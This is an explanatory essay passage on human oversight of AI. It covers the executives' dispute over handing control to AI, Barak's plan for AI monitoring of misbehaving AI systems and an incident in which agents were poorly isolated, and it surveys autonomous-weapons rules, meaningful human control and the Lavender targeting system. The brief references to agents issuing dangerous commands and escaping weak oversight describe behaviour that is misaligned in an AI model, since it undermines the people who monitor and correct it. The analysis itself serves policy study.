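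Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, denied the charge the same day in a post that NDTV Profit reproduces in full. He compares rule by AI to autocracy. Advocates of autocracy have always claimed that it makes better or faster decisions than democracy, and Amodei argues that people should not give up self-determination for efficiency even if the claim is true. He treats the automation of particular tasks, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug, as a separate question, and his view on it is mixed. He wants limits on using AI to build its own successors, and repeats Anthropic's statement that letting Claude do this fully autonomously would not be safe.

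Other executives had already distanced themselves from the idea of a handover. Sam Altman of OpenAI said he wanted people "to have the agency over the future", and Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that nobody should accept a "handover" of society. Amodei replied that rivals repeat such slogans while selling products that automate just as much as his. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, called handover a "silent consensus" and told Axios that it was "an extraordinarily common view in AI safety circles", though he said people don't always think a handover would be good.

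Amodei's distinction between governing and doing tasks is clear for choosing a government or driving a car, but less clear for a finance ministry whose AI systems forecast revenue, draft the budget and assess objections to it. Ministers would still sign the budget, but if nobody in the ministry could judge the work, they would be approving it on trust. The result might be similar to handing over power, even though no one had decided to do so. Mowshowitz accepts that Amodei's denial matches his earlier public statements, but wonders what democratic control would mean in practice.

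Mowshowitz also says that Jan Leike, a prominent researcher on making AI systems follow human intentions, rejects the supposed consensus, and that the computer scientist Boaz Barak wants people to stay in control with the help of AI monitoring. Under Barak's plan, well-behaved AI systems would have to stay ahead of badly behaved ones and keep them too weak to endanger the world. But Barak expects people to lose control quickly on the present course. Mowshowitz points out that the plan would also require a cap on the rate of progress, which Barak does not know how to set or enforce.

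Mowshowitz concludes that the companies have no real plan. He thinks every proposal for building superintelligence either hands over control, leads to something worse or is too unstable to last. The only plan he knows of that avoids these outcomes is not to build it. Readers who agree see the failures of oversight as an argument for a development ban, because they think no reviewer, human or artificial, could oversee a superintelligence once it existed. Several politicians drew this conclusion from Wang's warning, including Representative Yassamin Ansari, who called for a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence. Will Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, observed that Wang had not said Meta would slow down, and proposed to stop training new frontier models at once and negotiate a deal with China.

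Readers closer to Barak can see the same incidents as a list of things to fix. Staff looked into an alarm in June but let the test continue, the isolation was incomplete, and an automated check was far better than people at spotting dangerous commands. All of this can be improved, and improving it would protect people from agents that already exist, which a ban on superintelligence would not do. But better tools are an adequate answer only if they improve at least as fast as the systems they monitor, and the investigators' dependence on unreliable AI analysts suggests that the tools were not keeping up in the summer of 2026. Barak's own plan needs a way to slow progress as well as better tools, so it is closer to a pause than the dispute over handover might suggest.

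A third group thinks the dispute is about the wrong danger. The physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein, quoted by Common Dreams, denies that superintelligence is coming and sees the risk in the people who control the technology. Human oversight therefore doesn't reassure her if the wrong people are in charge.

Apollo Research's proposal does not require anyone to settle this first. Apollo warns about the risks of a handover and wants governments to get much better information quickly, through reports on how much of the relevant work companies have automated. These reports could record how many of an AI system's research decisions a person reviewed before they took effect, and how often the reviewer rejected them. If the rejection rate fell from 39 per cent to 3 per cent over a year, the system might have improved or its reviewers might have stopped reading. Planting errors for reviewers to catch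 would help to tell which.

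## Autonomous weapons, where all three responses are proposed together

Autonomous weapons are a hard case for human oversight because a mistake can kill someone and the overseer may have only seconds to prevent it. Governments have spent more than a decade discussing a ban, regulation and human control as parts of one agreement on these weapons.

The best-known proposal comes from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the laws of war. Its *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) defines an autonomous weapon as any weapon that, once a person has activated it, selects and attacks targets without further human action. The user gives the weapon a target profile, such as the radar signature of a type of warship, and it attacks whatever its sensors match to that profile. The user therefore doesn't know exactly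 what it will hit, or when and where.

A landmine meets this definition without any AI, because a footstep sets it off. A sophisticated drone may not meet it if a remote pilot makes every decision about whom to attack, according to News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026).

Armed forces already use autonomous weapons, mostly to shoot down missiles in places without civilians, and an operator can almost always intervene. Even so, in 2003 American Patriot batteries in Iraq, which were meant to stop missiles, shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, later found that the crews had learned to trust the system's software.

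### The two-tier proposal

The ICRC bases its argument on existing legal duties. Anyone who plans or orders an attack must distinguish fighters from civilians, avoid civilian harm disproportionate to the military gain, and take feasible precautions. A commander who chooses a target can make these judgments about that target, but one who activates an autonomous weapon doesn't know the target yet and must judge in advance whether every strike the weapon might make would be lawful. The commander can do this only if the range of possible strikes is small.

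The ICRC therefore wants a treaty that prohibits some autonomous weapons and restricts the rest. It would prohibit:

- weapons whose behaviour and effects their users cannot adequately understand, predict or explain, for example because the software keeps learning after activation
- weapons designed or used to attack people directly

Attacks on people would be prohibited because a person's legal status can change in a moment. A soldier who drops his rifle and raises his hands, or who is too badly wounded to fight, is no longer a lawful target. A weapon that targets the shape of a person with a rifle might attack the wounded soldier or a farmer with a hunting gun. A warship, by contrast, is a military object by its nature, though it too can surrender.

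For all other autonomous weapons, the treaty would limit the types of target and the duration, area and scale of use. Users could activate a weapon only where no civilians or civilian objects are present. A person would have to supervise it effectively and be able to intervene and deactivate it in time. Where necessary, the weapon would have to destroy or disable itself.

A made-up example shows why time and area matter. Suppose a weapon attacks anything with the shape and heat of a military lorry, and a civilian lorry matching that description enters the area once every ten hours on average. If these lorries arrive at random, the chance that at least one enters while the weapon is active is about 10 per cent over one hour (1 − e^−0.1) and 91 per cent over a day (1 − e^−2.4). Halving the area would roughly halve the number of lorries and reduce the one-hour chance to about 5 per cent.

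In the terms used so far, the proposal combines a use ban, regulation and a human on the loop. It also relies on a human in command, because somebody has to decide where and when to activate the weapon.

One objection is that supervision needs a radio link, which an enemy can jam. In 2024 Paul Mozur and Adam Satariano reported in the New York Times that Ukrainian companies were fitting cheap drones with software that keeps following a target the pilot has chosen, even if the signal is lost. The ICRC does not count such a drone as autonomous, because a person picked the target. But the obvious next step is a drone that finds its own target while its signal is jammed, which nobody could supervise in real time. Under the ICRC's rules it would have to disable itself, which an army under attack may regard as giving up the weapon.

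The roboticist Ronald Arkin has long made a different objection, that machines might one day obey the laws of war better than frightened or vengeful soldiers do. If he is right, a ban on weapons that attack people could lead to more civilian deaths. The ICRC would answer that the law requires humans to make these judgments, however accurate a machine is on average. Neither side can settle whether machines would obey the law better, because there is no public test of such a weapon against people who are surrendering, hiding or carrying tools that look like guns.

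A ban would also be hard to verify. A drone that needs its operator's approval to attack might be able to attack without it after a change in settings, and the wreckage would look the same either way. According to a news article, public information often does not establish how much a person was involved in a particular attack. Investigators would need the weapon's logs, and a state accused of a war crime has little reason to hand them over.

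### The American directive

The United States has had a policy on autonomous weapons since 2012. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), an updated version of Directive 3000.09, defines these weapons almost exactly as the ICRC does but does not prohibit any type. It requires that they be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and it sets out an approval procedure.

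Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development starts, and a slightly different group of three must approve it again before the military uses it. Among other things, the officials check that the weapon will complete its attacks within the time and area the commander intended, and that it will stop or ask an operator if it can't. Some weapons are exempt from this review, including supervised systems that defend bases and crewed ships against incoming missiles. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review for urgent military need.

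| | ICRC proposal | Directive 3000.09 (2023) |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons that attack people | Prohibited | Allowed if senior officials approve |
| Unpredictable weapons | Prohibited | Must pass realistic tests before use |
| Time and area | Strict limits for every weapon | Whatever the commander intends |
| Civilians | Use only where they are absent | Design must account for the risk to them |
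| Human role | Supervise, intervene, deactivate | "Appropriate levels" of judgment |
| Who could change the rules | The states that joined the treaty | The American government alone |

Both sets of rules would allow a gun that defends a ship against missiles. The ICRC's treaty would ban a sentry gun that shoots anyone who crosses a line, while the directive would require two approvals for it.

Most of the disagreement is over the word "appropriate". According to CNAS (2023), an American think tank, the phrase has been central to America's position at the UN. In a 2018 paper for the talks, the American government explained that no single level of human judgment suits every situation. That is reasonable, because nobody could approve each shot at a swarm of missiles. Human Rights Watch (2023) objects that the phrase is ambiguous and that the 2023 revision missed a chance to clarify it. This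 is also fair, because a flexible standard could still set a minimum and this one doesn't. An official could decide that one judgment at launch is appropriate for a weapon that then searches for targets for a week.

The directive also does not apply to the CIA, which has used armed drones abroad, or to the police and border guards, as the Harvard Human Rights Clinic points out.

American policy is moving towards more autonomy. In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update of the directive within 90 days, so parts of the 2023 text may already be out of date. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, a targeting doctrine from April describes a future shift from a human in the loop to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The Pentagon responded that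 a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. Both statements can be true, because the Pentagon was describing the present. In September Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered preparations for a separate command for autonomous warfare by October 2027, according to The National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*.

KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a survey by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress. The survey asked officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects about a 2021 memo on responsible AI. Four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the memo, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. The Pentagon office that teaches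 the guidelines had filled three of its ten posts. The sample is small, some of the projects were at an early stage, and the memo is separate from the directive. But the directive depends on the same kind of testing and monitoring, and the Pentagon will probably struggle to do either well with only three people teaching the guidelines.

### Meaningful human control

Many states and campaigners want a stricter standard than "appropriate" judgment, and the usual name for it is meaningful human control. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven gave the most influential account of it in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They adapted a theory of moral responsibility, according to which a person controls an action if whatever produces it responds to reasons and is the person's own. This gives two conditions:

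- **Tracking:** the system's behaviour responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons.
- **Tracing:** its actions can be traced back to at least one person in the chain of design and use who understands what the system can do and accepts that others may rightly hold them responsible for it.

"System" here includes the people and procedures around the machine. A landmine fails the tracking condition because it responds to weight. The soldier who laid it wanted to stop enemy soldiers, but it will also kill a child heavy enough to set it off. A ship's missile defence can meet the tracking condition in the open sea, where nearly everything that flies at the ship at missile speed is a missile. It also meets the tracing condition if the captain knows its weaknesses and decides when to switch it on.

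Nobody on the ship approves individual shots, so a weapon can be under meaningful control without a human in the loop. Reporting from the war in Gaza suggests that having a human in the loop does not guarantee meaningful control.

In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham published an investigation in +972 Magazine and Local Call, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. They described a system called Lavender that marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants early in the war. Officers spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a strike, mostly to check that the person was a man. One said he had "zero added value as a human". An internal check of a sample had found that about 10 per cent of the people marked had only a loose connection to militant groups or none. Some of these people shared a militant's name or used a phone that had once belonged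 to a militant.

The Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants. It described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence and said that analysts must examine each target independently. The six officers were anonymous, so outsiders cannot check their accounts, but their direct experience makes them a serious source. Even if the army requires an independent examination, officers may in practice spend only 20 seconds on each target.

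If the officers' account is accurate, the arrangement fails the tracking condition. Whether someone may be attacked should depend on whether he is a fighter, and checking that he is male does little to establish that. A man marked by mistake because of his phone would pass the check. If the 10 per cent error rate applied to the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it wrongly, though the army did not attack everyone on it.

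Under the tracing condition, the action does not trace back to the officer with 20 seconds, because he didn't know why the software had chosen a person. It may trace back to the commanders who approved using the list after learning its error rate. This avoids making the junior officer a moral crumple zone.

Twenty seconds per person adds up to about 206 hours for the whole list. Ten minutes each would have taken almost 6,200 hours, or two working weeks for 77 officers. A large army could have managed that, so it seems the hurry was at least partly a choice. More time would have helped only if the officers also had information from sources other than Lavender.

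Lavender also exposes a gap in the ICRC's proposal. Because a person authorised each strike, Lavender was not part of an autonomous weapon, and the ICRC's paper explicitly excludes software that supports human decisions. The senior review in the American directive would not have applied either, because that review covers only weapons that can attack without an operator choosing the target. An army could avoid a ban on autonomous weapons that attack people by adding an officer who approves each target in 20 seconds, much as employers in New York can avoid the rules on hiring software by saying that a person weighs the score. To prevent this, a treaty would need a standard for the quality of the human decision.

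The two conditions don't settle which reasons are relevant, or how much a commander must understand about a neural network that its designers only partly understand. Control also doesn't make an attack lawful, since a commander can have excellent control over a weapon and use it to kill civilians deliberately. Meaningful human control is therefore mainly a safeguard against accidents and careless use.

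### The talks in Geneva

Governments discuss these weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict weapons such as mines and prohibit blinding lasers. Its 128 members decide by consensus, so a single member can block a new protocol. The Japan Times (2021) reported that a review conference that year ended without progress after the United States, Japan and others blocked moves towards binding rules.

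The talks seemed to be going better by September 2026. According to a United Nations transcript, a group of government experts agreed on a set of elements for an international instrument after three years of work, but left open whether it would be legally binding. Stop Killer Robots (2026), an international campaign, had counted more than 70 states that were ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's draft. A year earlier, 42 states had said in a joint statement that they were ready to do so.

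The next review conference ended early on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (News, 2026) reports that members instead gave the experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. About 100 countries had wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this, according to *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* (Khaama Press). The Greek outlet InfoCom adds that some formal sessions were cancelled because Russia objected to the rules of procedure.

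Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement", while the ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. The result is an advance on 2021, because members have now agreed to write an instrument. But decisions in 2028 will still require consensus, and the mandate gives the three opponents no reason to change their minds. The reported agreement between Trump and Xi to keep humans involved in military decisions would not help much, because an officer who has only 20 seconds to decide would still count as involved.

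States still disagree about three matters:

- **Legal force.** A binding protocol would oblige the countries that joined it, while a political declaration would rely on reputation.
- **The standard of control.** Before the experts' session in March, one delegation wanted to prohibit any system that doesn't allow meaningful human control or "context-appropriate human judgement and control", the phrase used in the talks. Reaching Critical Will, which monitors disarmament meetings, also reports complaints that previously agreed wording on predictability, traceability and reliability had disappeared from the draft.
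- **The forum.** In October, 163 states backed a call in a UN General Assembly committee to negotiate an instrument. Supporters could draft a treaty outside the convention, where no opponent would have a veto.

States agreed the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines outside the convention, without the United States, Russia or China. Five European members decided to leave the ban in 2025 because they feared a Russian attack. A treaty on autonomous weapons without the main producers would have stronger rules but cover fewer of the weapons. It might still reduce trade in them and make them less acceptable. Supporters must judge whether such a treaty would be worth more than a weaker one that the producers might sign.

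### How much the layers add up to

Suppose, using invented numbers, that there are 1,000 attempts to use an autonomous weapon in a way that would unlawfully kill civilians. A ban deters 60 per cent of them. Safeguards such as a built-in limit on the area of operation stop 70 per cent of the rest, and human supervisors catch half of those that remain.

Now suppose 200 of the attempts come from people no layer reaches, such as an armed group that builds its own drones from commercial parts. The UN human rights office has warned that weapons of this kind could become increasingly accessible to armed groups and criminals. The three layers then apply only to the other 800 attempts.

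| Attempts remaining | Layers reach everyone | Layers miss 200 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1,000 | 800 + 200 |
| After the ban | 400 | 320 + 200 |
| After the safeguards | 120 | 96 + 200 |
| After human review | 60 | 48 + 200 = 248 |

In general, if U of N attempts are out of reach and the layers stop shares a, b and c of whatever reaches them,

attempts remaining = U + (N − U)(1 − a)(1 − b)(1 − c)

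Better layers cannot reduce the total below U. If the supervisors caught 90 per cent instead of half, about 210 attempts would remain instead of 248. Bringing half of the unreachable attempts within reach of the existing layers would leave 154. Here it would be better to spend money on controlling the supply of parts to armed groups than on training supervisors.

Testing each layer separately would not reveal the problem. Suppose researchers try all 1,000 attempts against each layer and find that the ban would stop 600, the safeguards 700 and the supervisors 500. Multiplying the failure rates suggests that 60 attempts would get past all three, but this calculation is valid only if the layers fail independently. If the same 200 attempts defeat every layer and the other failures are independent, about 209 get through. If the ban and the supervisors stop only attempts that the safeguards would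 have stopped anyway, 300 get through.

There are many reasons to expect safeguards on autonomous weapons to fail together. A commander who is willing to ignore a ban may also order technicians to remove the limit on the weapon's area of operation, and then supervise the attack himself. Jamming can cut off a supervisor's video and the remote stop command at once. A built-in timer that shuts the weapon down after an hour would work without a radio link, and it would also restrain a reckless operator if he could not reset it. It would not stop a group that built its own weapon without one.
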